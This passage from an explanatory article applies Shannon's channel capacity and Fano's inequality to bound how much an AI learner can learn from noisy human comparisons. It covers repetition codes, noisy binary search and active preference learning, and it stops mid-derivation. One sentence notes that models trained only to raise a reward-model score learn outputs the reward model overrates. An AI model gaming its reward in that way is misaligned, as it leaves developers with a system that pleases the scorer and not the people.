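# Shannon channel capacity as a limit on what a learner can take in from human feedback

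## Noisy channels, capacity and Shannon's theorem

Channel capacity is the largest average amount of information that a noisy channel can carry from a sender to a receiver in one use. Claude Shannon, then a mathematician at Bell Telephone Laboratories, introduced the quantity in *A Mathematical Theory of Communication* (1948), the paper that founded information theory. He proved that a sender who stays below the capacity can get a message through with almost no errors, and that no method can reliably send more than the capacity. Engineers apply the result to telephone lines, radio links and disk drives.

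The same mathematics applies to any learner that relies on unreliable answers. Developers train AI systems partly on human feedback, meaning the ratings, comparisons, corrections or text that people give the system. They want this feedback to convey a target, which is the values or intentions of the people concerned. People answer a limited number of questions and get some of them wrong. Treating their answers as the output of a noisy channel gives an upper limit on how much the learner can learn about the target from them, however it processes them. How much the limit matters depends on how many bits each answer carries and how many are needed to describe the target.

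### Bits and entropy

In Shannon's scheme, a communication system has a source that produces a message, a transmitter that turns the message into a signal, a channel that carries the signal and may disturb it, a receiver that reconstructs the message, and a destination. The message's meaning plays no part in the theory. The message matters only as one of a set of possible messages, and the system has to work for all of them because its designer does not know which will come up.

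A bit is the information in the answer to a yes/no question whose two answers were equally likely. Picking out one of eight equally likely messages takes three such questions, each of which halves the field, so the choice carries log₂ 8 = 3 bits. If some messages are likelier than others, fewer bits suffice on average. Entropy is the average number of bits needed to say which value an uncertain quantity has. For values with probabilities p₁, p₂ and so on, it is

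H = −(p₁ log₂ p₁ + p₂ log₂ p₂ + …)

One of Shannon's examples is a source that emits the letters A, B, C and D with probabilities 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and 1/8. Its entropy is 1.75 bits per letter, compared with 2 bits for four equally likely letters. The code 0, 10, 110, 111 averages exactly 1.75 binary digits per letter, because it uses one digit for A, two for B and three each for C and D.

A variable that takes two values, with probabilities p and 1 − p, has binary entropy H₂(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂ (1 − p). A fair coin has H₂(0.5) = 1 bit, a coin that lands heads 16% of the time has H₂(0.16) = 0.634 bits, and a coin with two heads has 0 bits.

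Shannon also derived the formula from three requirements: the measure should vary continuously with the probabilities, it should grow with the number of equally likely options, and it should stay the same when a choice is split into stages. Only this formula meets all three, apart from the choice of unit. He put little weight on the derivation, though, and thought the definition would have to be justified by its consequences. Polyanskiy and Wu (2023), in *Information Theory*, likewise prefer Shannon's measure to its rivals because it can be used to answer exact questions about how far one can compress data and how fast one can transmit it.

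### Mutual information and equivocation

Mutual information is the average number of bits by which seeing one quantity reduces uncertainty about another. A throw of a fair die has an entropy of log₂ 6 = 2.585 bits. Learning whether the throw was even or odd leaves three equally likely faces, or log₂ 3 = 1.585 bits of uncertainty. The mutual information between the face and its parity is the difference, 1 bit. Mutual information is symmetric, so learning the face also reduces uncertainty about the parity by 1 bit.

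On a noisy channel, some uncertainty about the message remains after the receiver has seen the output. Shannon called this remaining uncertainty the equivocation. His example is a line that carries 1,000 binary digits per second and flips one in a hundred at random. The equivocation is H₂(0.01) = 0.081 bits per digit, and subtracting it leaves 919 bits per second. Subtracting only the ten expected errors would give 990, which is too high because the receiver does not know which digits are wrong. The same method would give 500 bits per second for a line whose output is unrelated to its input, since half the digits would be right by chance, even though such a line conveys no information.

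Suppose an observer can see both what the sender sent and what the receiver got, and can send corrections to the receiver over a second, noiseless channel. Shannon proved that this second channel needs a capacity equal to the equivocation. If it has less, some fraction of the errors will remain uncorrected.

In a binary symmetric channel, a yes/no answer is wrong with the same probability whichever answer is true. Suppose that probability is 0.16 and the two true answers are equally likely, so the receiver starts with 1 bit of uncertainty. After hearing "yes", the receiver assigns a probability of 0.84 to yes and 0.16 to no, which leaves an equivocation of H₂(0.16) = 0.634 bits. The mutual information is therefore 1 − 0.634 ≈ 0.37 bits, little more than a third of what a fully reliable answer would carry.

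### Capacity

The information that gets through depends on both the noise and how the sender uses the channel. If the true answer is "yes" nine times out of ten, the receiver knows most of it beforehand, and the same 84-percent-reliable answer carries only 0.14 bits. Channel capacity is the largest mutual information between input and output that one use of a channel allows, over all ways of choosing the inputs, so it doesn't depend on how the sender uses the channel. The binary symmetric channel reaches its capacity of 1 − H₂(p) when both inputs are used equally often (Moitra, 2022, *Error Correction and Shannon's Noisy Coding Theorem*). The table gives this capacity for several error rates, the number of uses per message bit that it implies, and the error that remains after taking the majority of three answers.

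| Probability of a wrong answer | Capacity in bits | Uses per message bit at capacity | Error after majority of three |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 0.01 | 0.92 | 1.1 | 0.03% |
| 0.10 | 0.53 | 1.9 | 2.8% |
| 0.16 | 0.37 | 2.7 | 6.9% |
| 0.30 | 0.12 | 8.4 | 21.6% |
| 0.45 | 0.007 | 138 | 42.5% |
| 0.50 | 0 | no number suffices | 50% |

Capacity falls most steeply where errors are rare and levels off towards zero as answers approach coin flips. An error rate of 1 percent reduces capacity by 8 percent, and a person who is right 55 percent of the time conveys less than a hundredth of a bit per answer.

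### Repetition and better codes

The obvious remedy for noise is to ask the same question again and take the majority answer. If each answer is wrong with probability f and the errors are independent, the majority of three answers is wrong when at least two of them are, which has probability 3f² − 2f³. For f = 0.16 this is 0.069, so asking three times reduces the error rate from 16 to about 7 percent. This takes three uses of the channel per message bit, a rate of one third.

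In a widely used textbook, MacKay (2003) shows that the majority vote is the best possible decision here if the receiver has an even prior, meaning that it treats the possible messages as equally likely before any output arrives. Each vote multiplies the odds of the message it favors by (1 − f)/f, which is 5.25 in the worked example. In a two-to-one split, two opposing votes cancel, so the receiver has the same 16 percent chance of error as with a single answer. The improvement comes from unanimous votes, which occur about 60 percent of the time and are wrong in only 0.7 percent of cases.

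Further repetition reduces the error slowly. Five answers bring it to 3.2 percent, and it takes about 37 to bring it below one in a million. Moitra notes that the number of repetitions per bit must grow with the logarithm of the message length just to keep the chance of any mistake in the whole message fixed. Moitra adds that until 1948 most scientists thought something like this was inevitable under any scheme.

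A code can do better by spreading a message over many uses, so that each digit helps protect several others. In an example Shannon gives, a channel carries binary digits in blocks of seven, and the noise either leaves a block alone or flips exactly one of its digits, with all eight cases equally likely. Identifying the case that occurred takes log₂ 8 = 3 bits, which leaves 4 of the 7 for the message, so the capacity is 4/7 of a bit per digit. A code by Richard Hamming achieves this. The sender transmits four message digits and three check digits, choosing each check digit to make the number of ones even in a certain group of four. The receiver counts the ones in each group and writes 1 for an odd count and 0 for an even one. Read as a binary number, these three digits give the position of the wrong digit, or zero if there is none.

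Real noise often causes more than one error per block. When each digit has an independent 0.1 probability of error, Hamming's code leaves about 7 percent of the message digits wrong, by MacKay's figures. Sending each digit three times and taking the majority leaves about 3 percent wrong, but at a lower rate. Longer codes are needed to get both a low error and a high rate. MacKay gives the example of disk drives that corrupt a tenth of their digits. Making one drive with an error rate of 10⁻¹⁵ by repetition would take about sixty of them. Because the capacity is 0.53, which is more than one half, two drives would be enough with the right code, though MacKay adds that they might have to be larger than a gigabyte for a long enough code to fit.

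### The two halves of the theorem

Shannon's theorem concerns a source that produces H bits per second and a channel with a capacity of C bits per second. If H is at most C, some coding system can transmit the source's output with as small a frequency of errors as desired. If H is greater than C, every encoding leaves an equivocation (the receiver's remaining uncertainty about what was sent) of at least H − C bits per second, and some encodings come as close to that minimum as desired.

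In the worked example, 1,000 answers can carry up to 366 bits, so a sender who uses them for a 500-bit message must leave the receiver at least 134 bits short. The sender can transmit 366 of the bits almost perfectly and drop the rest, which is how Shannon shows that this minimum is attainable. But the receiver will almost never get the whole message right. Moitra states that above capacity, the probability of decoding the entire message correctly goes to zero as the message grows.

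The upper limit comes from counting. In 1,000 uses the channel will almost certainly produce close to 160 wrong answers. There are roughly 2⁶³⁴ ways to place that many errors, all about equally probable, and the exponent is 1,000 times the entropy, 0.634. Shannon proved the general result that, apart from a set of negligible total probability, long random sequences all have nearly the same probability, and the entropy determines how many there are. Information theorists call these typical sequences. Each message can thus turn into any of about 2⁶³⁴ strings of answers, out of 2¹⁰⁰⁰ possible strings. For the receiver to tell the messages apart, their sets of strings must hardly overlap, so there is room for about 2¹⁰⁰⁰ ÷ 2⁶³⁴ = 2³⁶⁶ messages, which is 366 bits, or 0.366 bits per use.

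Shannon used random codes to show that a sender can come close to this number. Suppose the sender wants to convey 300 bits in 1,000 uses and assigns each of the 2³⁰⁰ messages a string of 1,000 digits chosen by coin flips. The receiver gets a garbled string and lists the 2⁶³⁴ or so inputs that could plausibly have produced it. The true one is almost certainly on the list. The expected number of wrong messages on the list by chance is about 2³⁰⁰ × 2⁶³⁴ ÷ 2¹⁰⁰⁰ = 2⁻⁶⁶. For longer blocks at the same rate, this expected number shrinks further, and so does the chance of an untypical number of errors. Since the error probability averaged over all random codes is small, at least one code must have a small error probability. In a last step, Moitra discards the half of the messages most prone to error, which leaves every remaining message with a small error probability and reduces the 300 bits to 299.

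The argument proves that good codes exist without producing a usable one. The receiver in the proof would have to search an impractically long list, and Shannon admitted that, except in a few simple cases, nobody had explicitly described codes that approach the ideal. Engineers have since found practical codes that come very close to the limit when blocks are long.

### The data processing and Fano inequalities

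The data processing inequality, which helps connect capacity with learning, is the theorem that no computation on a signal can increase its information about the source. In *An Introductory Guide to Fano's Inequality with Applications in Statistical Estimation*, Scarlett and Cevher (2019) write that if an estimate V̂ depends on a message V only through observations Y, then the mutual information between V and V̂ is at most the mutual information between V and Y.

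The majority vote is an example. Three independent answers to the same yes/no question, each wrong with probability 0.16, carry 0.709 bits about the true answer. This is less than three times the 0.366 bits in a single answer because the answers partly repeat one another. The majority verdict carries only 0.639 bits. It discards the difference between a unanimous result and a split one, and no later calculation on the verdict can recover it. The condition on V̂ matters because a receiver with some other source of evidence about V can end up with more information about V than Y contained.

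Fano's inequality turns a shortage of information into a minimum probability of error. If the message is one of M equally likely possibilities and the receiver has obtained I bits about it, then

probability of error ≥ 1 − (I + 1) / log₂ M

The denominator is the initial uncertainty, and errors can become rare only when I is close to it. Suppose the message is one of 1,024, which is 10 bits, and the receiver gets ten answers from the channel in the worked example, with independent errors. The answers supply at most 3.66 bits, so any receiver is wrong at least 53 percent of the time. The formula rules out perfect success with fewer than 25 answers, and does not guarantee success with 25 or more.

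Scarlett and Cevher also give a version for a receiver whose guess only needs to be close to the message. If up to 16 of the 1,024 messages count as close enough to any given guess, the denominator falls from 10 bits to log₂ (1,024/16) = 6, and the minimum error after ten answers falls to 22 percent. With only two possible messages, the simple formula gives no useful bound because its right-hand side is negative. A sharper form of the inequality gives a minimum error of exactly 0.16 for a single answer carrying 0.366 bits.

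### What the theorem assumes

The theorem in its basic form rests on several conditions:

- Sender and receiver know the channel law, that is, how probable each output is for each input. A receiver who takes answers to be 99 percent reliable when they are 84 percent reliable will draw overconfident conclusions from them.
- The channel is memoryless, which means that the noise on one use does not depend on earlier uses. Raters who share a misunderstanding violate this.
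- The channel is stationary: its noise follows the same law throughout. A learner that influences the people who judge it can change the law as it goes.
- Blocks are long. The error goes to zero only as the number of uses grows, and a sender with few uses must accept a lower rate or more errors.
- Sender and receiver agreed on a code beforehand, so the receiver knows which input strings stand for which messages.

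The impossibility half of the theorem needs far fewer conditions. On a memoryless channel, n uses never convey more than n times the capacity, whether n is small or large, and a receiver that doesn't know the channel law or lacks a code can't exceed that limit. Polyanskiy and Wu devote a section of their book to the theorem that adding a return link from receiver to sender leaves the capacity of a stationary memoryless channel unchanged. (Information theorists call this link "feedback", but it is different from human feedback.) The promise of nearly error-free transmission does depend on the extra conditions. The need for a code is the hardest to meet with human raters, who answer the questions put to them and have no code for conveying their values through a thousand answers.

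### How developers train models on comparisons and rewards

Developers of large language models start with a network trained to predict the text in a very large collection. To steer the network towards what people want, they have it produce two outputs for the same request and ask a person which is better. They collect many thousands of these comparisons, each of which is, in its simplest form, a yes/no answer.

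They then commonly train a reward model, a second network that scores outputs in the human's place. The usual method assumes that a person prefers output A to output B with probability 1/(1 + e⁻ᵈ), where d is A's score minus B's. Equal scores give an even chance, and a difference of 1.66 gives 84 percent. Training adjusts the scores to make the choices people actually made as probable as possible.

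In the last stage, the language model writes outputs, the reward model scores them, and a reinforcement learning algorithm makes high-scoring outputs more likely. Developers usually add a penalty for moving far from the original network, because a model trained only to raise its score learns to produce outputs that the reward model overrates. Some methods skip the reward model and train the language model directly on the comparisons.

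Rewards can also come from automatic checks. In tasks such as programming and mathematics, developers often let the model make one complete attempt, called an episode, and then reward it based on a check, such as whether its program passes the tests. An episode may contain thousands of steps, and the reward for all of them may be a single pass or fail.

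## Human feedback as a channel: deriving the bound

In the channel model of human feedback, the message is the target the learner must identify. The learner asks a person a question, usually a comparison between two outputs, and the person answers with some chance of error. The learner chooses its next question based on the answers so far. After the last question, it computes a policy, a rule for what to do in each situation.

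In *Information-Based Complexity, Feedback and Dynamics in Convex Programming*, Raginsky and Rakhlin (2010) analyzed a setup with the same structure. Their learner looks for the lowest point of an unknown function by querying an oracle, which knows the function and gives noisy answers about any point the learner names. The learner can base each query on all earlier queries and answers but has no other access to the function. A person answering questions about their own preferences can take the oracle's place.

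The derivation uses these symbols:

- V is the target.
- S is everything the learner knows about the target from other sources, such as the text it trained on before any feedback.
- Xᵢ is the i-th question, and n is the number of questions.
- Uᵢ is the true answer to that question, which V and Xᵢ together determine.
- Yᵢ is the answer the person actually gives.
- C is the capacity of one answer, and π is the final policy.

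In the model, the chance of an error depends only on the true answer Uᵢ, not on earlier questions and answers or on S.

### The derivation

The bound says that the policy's information about the target is at most what the learner had from elsewhere plus the number of answers times the capacity of each:

I(V; π) ≤ I(V; S) + nC

It follows in four steps.

1. The learner computes π from S, the questions and the answers, perhaps with some coin flips that have nothing to do with V. By the data processing inequality, π has no more information about V than S, the questions and the answers have together.
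2. By the chain rule, the information in several observations is a sum in which each observation counts only for what it adds to the earlier ones. The total is therefore I(V; S), plus what each question adds, plus what each answer adds.
3. The questions add nothing. The learner chose Xᵢ on the basis of S and the earlier answers, so anyone who already has these learns nothing more about V from seeing the question.
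4. Each answer adds at most C. What it adds is the learner's uncertainty about Yᵢ just before it arrives, minus the uncertainty that would remain if the learner knew V. The uncertainty before it arrives is at most H(Yᵢ). The uncertainty that would remain is pure noise, H(Yᵢ | Uᵢ), because V and the question fix the true answer. The difference is at most H(Yᵢ) − H(Yᵢ | Uᵢ), which is the mutual information between the true answer and the given one, and no choice of question can push that above C.

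Scarlett and Cevher prove the part about questions and answers as a lemma for queries that depend on earlier results. They warn that even if all targets were equally likely at the start, they may not be once the learner has picked a question in response to earlier answers. The hundredth answer may therefore carry less information than the first. Once the learner is 90 percent sure of the true answer to a question, for instance, the answer it receives adds only 0.14 bits.

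The bound doesn't depend on the learner's algorithm. A larger reward model or a longer training run may use the answers better, but cannot extract more information than they contain. Artificial comparisons don't raise this limit either. If a developer trains a reward model on 10,000 human answers and has it label a million new pairs, those labels are computed from the 10,000 answers and add no information about the target. If another model labels the pairs using its own knowledge, that knowledge belongs in S. So does what a language model learns about human values from ordinary text, which may be a large amount.

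### Fifty comparisons for a million targets

Fano's inequality turns the bound into a minimum number of questions, but it applies to guesses about the target, not to policies. Raginsky and Rakhlin address this by considering a set of targets so different that no solution is good for two of them. Anyone who has the policy can then guess the target by picking the one for which the policy does best. This guess is right whenever the policy is good for the true target, so the policy must fail at least as often as the best possible guess.

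Suppose there are 2²⁰ such targets (about a million), all equally likely, and the learner knows nothing else about which is the true one. Each comparison is wrong with probability 0.16 and carries up to 0.366 bits. For an error rate of 5 percent, Fano's inequality requires

I(V; π) ≥ 0.95 × 20 − 1 = 18 bits

Dividing 18 by 0.366 gives 49.2, so the learner needs at least 50 comparisons. The 1 in this formula is the uncertainty about whether the guess is right, rounded up to one bit. Scarlett and Cevher also give the unrounded version, which uses H₂(0.05) = 0.29 bits and raises the minimum to 52.

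Several changes to the example move this number:

- If other sources already supply 10 of the bits, only 8 have to come from the person, and the minimum falls from 50 to 22.
- If each policy is good enough for 1,024 of the targets, the learner only has to find the right group, which takes 10 bits instead of 20. The minimum is then 24.
- Each doubling of the number of targets adds one bit and about 2.6 comparisons.

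The minimum also applies to any learner that succeeds at least 95 percent of the time whatever the target is, because such a learner must succeed at least that often on average over equally likely targets. The targets therefore don't have to be equally likely in reality, and Raginsky and Rakhlin call the random draw fictitious.

### Questions in place of a code

The impossibility half of Shannon's theorem applies to human feedback because the derivation doesn't assume a code. The half that guarantees nearly error-free transmission requires a code, which people comparing outputs don't have.

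The learner's questions must serve as the code. Each target determines a string of true answers to a list of n questions, and that string is the target's codeword. If two targets have almost the same string, a few wrong answers can make the learner confuse them. Asking one question many times is a repetition code. If the learner could ask "Is your target in this set?" about any set of targets, it could choose each set by flipping a coin for every target, and the strings of true answers would form the kind of random code that Shannon used in his proof. But no one could answer a question about half a million sets of values. A comparison between two outputs can only separate the targets that favor one from the targets that favor the other.

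Group testing, one of Scarlett and Cevher's main examples, shows how much the choice of questions matters. A tester looks for a few defective items among many by testing them in pools. A test is positive if the pool contains at least one defective item, and noise flips some of the results. The method was first proposed during the Second World War to find syphilis among US draftees by mixing their blood samples.

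Now suppose that a person objects to 10 of 1,000 topics, and that the learner can show them a draft on any number of topics and ask whether it contains anything objectionable. There are about 2⁷⁸ possible sets of 10 topics, so if the answers are wrong 16 percent of the time, the learner needs at least 200 questions to identify the set with a 5 percent error rate. The reply to a draft on a single topic carries only 0.016 bits, because the true answer is "no" 99 times out of 100. If the draft touches on about 67 topics, it has an even chance of including an objectionable one, and the reply carries the full 0.366 bits.

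### Noisy twenty questions

Simple questions come close to capacity in one well-studied case. Alfréd Rényi described a version of twenty questions in which one player thinks of a number, the other asks yes/no questions, and the answers are lies with a known probability. Stanislaw Ulam independently proposed a variant in which the answering player chooses when to lie but can lie only a fixed number of times. *Reducing Guesswork via an Unreliable Oracle* (2017) points out that Rényi's version is essentially the problem of sending a message over a binary symmetric channel with a noiseless return link. The number is the message, and the asker's ability to use earlier answers is the return link.

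Ordinary bisection fails in this game because one wrong answer sends the search into the wrong half, where it can never find the number (Kaspi, Shayevitz and Javidi, *Searching with Measurement Dependent Noise*, 2016). Michael Horstein found a remedy in his work on communication. The receiver keeps a probability for every possible number, and the sender always reports whether the true number lies above or below the median of this distribution (summarized in *Deterministic and Probabilistic Binary Search in Graphs*, 2015). The sender needs no code and only has to answer the receiver's question truthfully.

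Suppose the number lies between 0 and 1 and the answers are wrong 16 percent of the time. The first question is whether the number is above 0.5. If the answer is "yes", the upper half then has probability 0.84 and the lower half 0.16. The new median is 0.70, rather than the 0.75 of ordinary bisection, because the lower half still has some probability. If the first answer was wrong, later answers will keep pointing downwards and move the median back below 0.5. The two answers to a question about the median are equally likely, so each reply carries the full 0.366 bits.

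Marat Burnashev and Kamil Zigangirov later used a version of Horstein's scheme to search for a point on a line, and Ofer Shayevitz and Meir Feder proved the scheme optimal for communication. By the formula in Kaspi and colleagues' paper, the average number of questions for M possible numbers and an error probability ε is, apart from a much smaller term,

log₂ M / C + log₂ (1/ε) / C₁

Here p is the probability of a wrong answer, and C₁ = (1 − 2p) log₂ ((1 − p)/p) is the average weight of evidence, in bits, that one answer gives for a true hypothesis over its opposite. When p = 0.16, C₁ is 1.63. For a million numbers and a 5 percent error rate, the formula gives 54.7 + 2.7, or about 57 questions.

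Fano's inequality gives a minimum of 52 questions. Much of the gap comes from how the learner uses its permitted errors. *Sharp Noisy Binary Search with Monotonic Probabilities* (2023) describes a trick for closing it. With a probability just under 5 percent, the learner skips the questions and gives a wrong answer, and otherwise it searches very carefully. This multiplies the leading term by 0.95, reducing it to 52. The trick lowers the average number of questions, but it is of little use to anyone who wants a good policy.

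Repetition does much worse. To find one of a million numbers by ordinary bisection, the learner needs 20 correct answers in a row. If it asks each question the same number of times and takes the majority answer, it must ask each one 13 times, for a total of 260 questions, to keep the total error below 5 percent. This is the logarithmic overhead of a repetition code again, as *The Geometry of Generalized Binary Search* (2009) also points out.

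Numbers on a line are convenient because a median question nearly always exists. *Noisy searching* (Dereniowski, Łukasiewicz and Uznański, 2021) studies searches where the learner often can't split the possibilities evenly, for instance because one of them already has most of the probability. The possibilities form a network. The learner proposes one, and the reply either accepts it or names a neighbor closer to the target, much as a person might improve a draft by suggesting a small change. For any network with a million equally likely targets, an error rate of 16 percent per reply and a final error of 5 percent, the paper's theorem guarantees success with at most 69 questions on average. So a learner can do without perfectly balanced questions by asking moderately more of them, as long as some reply always points towards the target.

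### Why a return link does not raise capacity

A learner cannot get more than C bits from each answer by adapting its questions. Shannon proved in 1956 that a return link leaves the capacity of a stationary memoryless channel unchanged, a theorem restated in lecture notes on MIT OpenCourseWare. It holds because, as derived above, an answer adds at most C bits whatever came before it, even if the sender knows every earlier output and chooses the next input accordingly.

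In Rényi's game, a fixed list of questions therefore needs about as many answers as an adaptive search when the learner wants to locate the number very precisely. Kaspi and colleagues note that at any fixed precision, adaptive searches still reach the same error rate sooner. Adaptive searches also have a simple rule for choosing the next question, whereas a good fixed list has to be a good code.

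The equality does not hold if the noise depends on the question. Kaspi and colleagues give the example of looking for a lifeboat in satellite images, where pictures of large areas contain more clouds and waves that look like the boat. When larger search areas mean more noise, adaptive searches need fewer questions by a constant factor, which can be arbitrarily large. An adaptive search can soon move on to small areas, where answers are more reliable, while a fixed list has to cover everything with broad questions. Three rounds are enough to get the full benefit, with the questions in each round fixed before it starts, based on earlier answers. A developer who collects comparisons in a few large batches could lose little by not adapting after every answer, provided people's reliability varies with the question in a similar way.

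Answers can also become less informative as the learner approaches its goal. Raginsky and Rakhlin show that this happens in many optimization problems and call it a law of diminishing returns. In their simplest example, the learner minimizes ½(x − θ)² for an unknown θ and receives noisy reports of the function's value and slope. As the permitted error shrinks, the learner has to distinguish values of θ that are closer together. Two close values produce almost the same reports wherever the learner asks, so it learns less from each query, and halving the permitted error doubles the number of queries it needs. In Rényi's game, by contrast, halving the interval that contains the number always takes about 2.7 more answers.

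The same effect applies to comparisons between outputs. In the usual model, people choose the better output 84 percent of the time if the scores differ by 1.66. If the scores differ by only 0.1, people choose the better output 52.5 percent of the time, and the answer carries at most 0.002 bits about which is better. Once a model's outputs are all nearly equally good, comparing them provides very little information.

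### Choosing which comparisons to ask for

Active preference learning means choosing comparisons for the information they are expected to provide. One rule is to ask the question whose answer has the greatest expected mutual information with the target, given the answers so far. In Rényi's game, this rule gives Horstein's question about the median. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), a statistical review, lists this criterion with two simpler ones, the variance of the estimated score difference and the entropy of the predicted answer. The review also treats choosing whom to ask as part of the problem, since some people's answers are more informative than others'.

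The entropy of the answer can overstate how much a learner gains from comparing two outputs. If the learner is certain that the outputs are equally good, it expects either answer with probability one half, so the answer has an entropy of 1 bit, but all of it is noise. If the learner instead knows that one output is better by 1.66 but has no idea which, the answer still has an entropy of 1 bit, and 0.366 bits of it are information.

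Developers often use disagreement between models as a rough substitute. *Efficient Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback via Bayesian Preference Inference* (2025) recounts that Christiano and colleagues did this in 2017, in their early work on learning from human comparisons. They trained several reward predictors and asked people about the pairs on which the predictors disagreed most. If every predictor gives the two options in a pair even odds, the predictors agree, so the learner avoids a useless question.

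A learner that tries to maximize reward should consider how useful each bit is, as well as how many bits it gets per answer. Lu, Van Roy and colleagues (2021), in *Reinforcement Learning, Bit by Bit*, argue that such a learner has to weigh the benefit of each bit against the effort of getting it. They consider an environment with several coins of unknown bias, in which the learner tosses one coin at a time. If heads earn a reward, the learner should find a coin that often lands heads. Finding out whether a bad coin lands heads 20 or 25 percent of the time would give it information but wouldn't help it earn more reward. In the terms of the bound, the learner can choose a smaller target than the complete truth about what people want. Lu and colleagues say that researchers in their field have mostly worked on computation and paid little attention to which information a learner should seek and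 keep.

Qi, Yang and colleagues (2025) apply the idea to human comparisons in *Sample-Efficient Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback via Information-Directed Sampling*. Their algorithm maximizes the sum of the expected reward and the expected information gain about its environment. For small environments that a table can describe completely, they prove a limit on the total reward the algorithm loses while learning. The limit grows with the square root of the number of states times the number of actions. *Towards Optimality in Active Preference Learning* (2026) proves a guarantee on the number of comparisons that depends on how hard the specific problem is, whereas earlier guarantees assumed the worst case.

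Experiments with these methods have had mixed results. In *Maximizing the efficiency of human feedback in AI alignment*, Chouliaras and Chatzopoulos (2025) compared several ways to pair outputs. The best was a Swiss tournament, which has several rounds and no eliminations, with pairings based on estimated information gain. It clearly beat random pairing when only a small number of human answers could be collected.

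*Efficient Exploration at Scale* (Asghari, Chute and colleagues, 2026), from Google DeepMind, reports the largest gain. The researchers trained Gemma language models with a method that updates the models as answers come in and chooses comparisons partly for their information. With fewer than 20,000 labels, it matched a standard method that used 200,000 labels collected in advance. By extrapolation, they expect a million labels to be as effective as a billion under the standard method. The method also differs from the standard one in other ways, so not all of the tenfold gain is due to better questions. If each label is a choice between two responses, it carries at most one bit, so less than 20,000 bits about people's preferences, on top of what Gemma already had, must be enough to match the standard method's performance with 200,000 labels.

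Two other tests found that choosing questions actively had little or no advantage over choosing them at random. *Subspace Inference Enables Efficient Active Reward Learning from Preferences* (2026) compares methods on simulated control tasks. Active choice helped in many tasks when artificial answers always favored the attempt with the higher total reward, but with answers from crowd workers, no method did better by choosing its questions than by asking at random. *Random Is Hard to Beat* (2026) tests active choice for a language model that learns directly from comparisons of its own current outputs, and finds that random choice is hard to beat.

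One likely reason is that a learner needs a model of how people answer to calculate expected information. If that model is wrong, for instance if it treats many people with different opinions as one consistent person, the learner may use up its questions on pairs that are merely confusing. Another likely reason is that random pairs of a capable model's own outputs may already be good questions, leaving little to gain. The capacity bound holds in both cases, but a developer can't tell from it how far random questions fall below the limit.

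### People who teach on purpose

So far the person has only answered questions, but someone who wants the learner to succeed can also choose which examples to show. In machine teaching, a teacher who knows both the target and the learner's method looks for the smallest set of examples that will lead the learner to the target.

Suppose the target is a cutoff somewhere among a million numbers, and an example is a number with a correct label, "below" or "above". A learner that sees random examples needs more than a million of them on average to find the cutoff exactly. A learner that chooses which numbers to ask about needs 20. A teacher can show the learner the cutoff with two examples, the last number below it and the first number above it.

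Two labels carry at most 2 bits, but the learner ends up with 20. The other bits come from the teacher's choice of numbers. There are about a million pairs of neighboring numbers, so picking one pair conveys about 20 bits. The bound still holds, but the input to the channel is now the whole example, not just its label, so the capacity per use is much larger.

Cooperative inverse reinforcement learning models teaching through action as a game between a person and a robot. Both receive the same reward, but only the person knows what it depends on. The person often does best by taking actions that bring in less immediate reward but give the robot more information about what to aim for. For example, a cook who would rather eat a large portion of one dish might prepare small portions of several to show a kitchen robot what they like. If the robot mistakes this lesson for an ordinary meal, it will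 conclude that the cook likes small portions.

Shannon's theorem requires the sender and receiver to agree on a code. If people could fully meet this requirement, it would hardly matter which outputs they were asked to compare. A person who could write down their values as 20 binary digits could protect them with an error-correcting code, then pick the left output for each 0 and the right output for each 1. But people don't have their values in that form. They can often tell which of two outputs they prefer without being able to say what general standard they are applying, so they can't teach in the most efficient way.

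### Corrections over a side channel

A person can also look at what the learner has concluded and correct it, like the observer in Theorem 10 of Shannon's 1948 paper, who sends corrections over a second channel. The observer can remove "all but an arbitrarily small fraction" of the errors if that channel's capacity equals the equivocation, but not if it is smaller.

The proof is again a counting argument. If a long message has a total equivocation of E bits, about 2ᴱ originals could plausibly have led to what the receiver got, and identifying the right one takes E bits. Conversely, a correction signal can't reduce the receiver's uncertainty by more than the signal's own entropy. On a binary symmetric channel, the observer only has to report which digits are wrong. For 1,000 digits with an error rate of 16 percent, this report takes 634 bits, more than the 366 bits the original transmission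 got across.

In the example with a million targets, a learner that has asked 30 questions has at most 11 of the 20 bits, so later corrections have to supply at least 9 more. If the corrections are comparisons with the same reliability, the learner needs about 25 of them, for a total of about 55, which is 20 divided by 0.366. Corrections therefore count towards the same total as the original answers. They reduce the number of exchanges only if each one carries more information than a comparison does, as a written explanation might.

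Unlike a human supervisor, Shannon's observer also sees everything the receiver recovered. A language model's conclusions about its target are spread over billions of parameters, and the supervisor sees only some of the behavior they produce. Errors that would show up only in other situations go uncorrected, regardless of the correction channel's capacity.

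## How many bits a human judgment carries

The bound in the previous section multiplies the number of answers by the capacity of one answer. The examples put that capacity at 0.366 bits, assuming people get 16 percent of comparisons wrong. Researchers would have to know the target already to observe this error rate directly, but they can measure how often two people give the same answer and, with a few assumptions, calculate the capacity from that.

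### What a label carries information about

A label is a recorded answer, such as "A is better". Its entropy measures only how varied the answers are, so even a label chosen by a fair coin flip has an entropy of 1 bit. The information a label carries about the rater's opinion depends on how consistently people choose. The information it carries about the target, meaning the values the developer wants to learn, also depends on whether the rater's opinion matches those values.

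In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), participants compared two answers to questions they had once asked ChatGPT, one written with access to personal information about them and one without. Three days later, ten of them repeated 75 comparisons without seeing their earlier choices, and preferred the same answer 68 percent of the time. If each choice departs from the person's settled opinion with the same probability, independently of the other choice, that probability is 0.2, and a choice carries 0.28 bits about the opinion. If the settled opinion in turn matches the target 84 percent of the time, the choice matches the target 70 percent of the time and carries only 0.12 bits about it.

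Information about the target is also lost when each rater is consistent but raters disagree with each other. *How Humans Help LLMs* (2025) points out that reward models are usually trained as if each label were a random draw from the preferences of a population. If the population is split 84 to 16 on every pair and everyone answers consistently, a label carries one bit about the person who gave it, but only 0.37 bits about which output the majority prefers.

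Raters can also overlook a difference that would matter to them. Xing (2026), in *Attention-Limited Reward Learning*, models this by multiplying the score difference between two outputs by an attention factor, β. At β = 0, raters choose at random. If one output scores 1.66 higher but the learner doesn't know which, a label carries 0.37 bits at β = 1, 0.11 bits at β = 0.5 and 0.005 bits at β = 0.1. By Xing's formula, a learner at β = 0.1 needs at least 118 labels to tell which output is better with a 5 percent chance of error. An even split of votes may mean that two outputs are equally good, or that one has a flaw few raters noticed. Xing calls these cases "hard because close" and "hard because hidden", and shows that a learner can't tell them apart from the votes alone.

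### From agreement to capacity

If two raters each err with probability p, independently of one another, they agree when both are right or both are wrong. Their agreement rate A is therefore

A = (1 − p)² + p²

and solving for p gives

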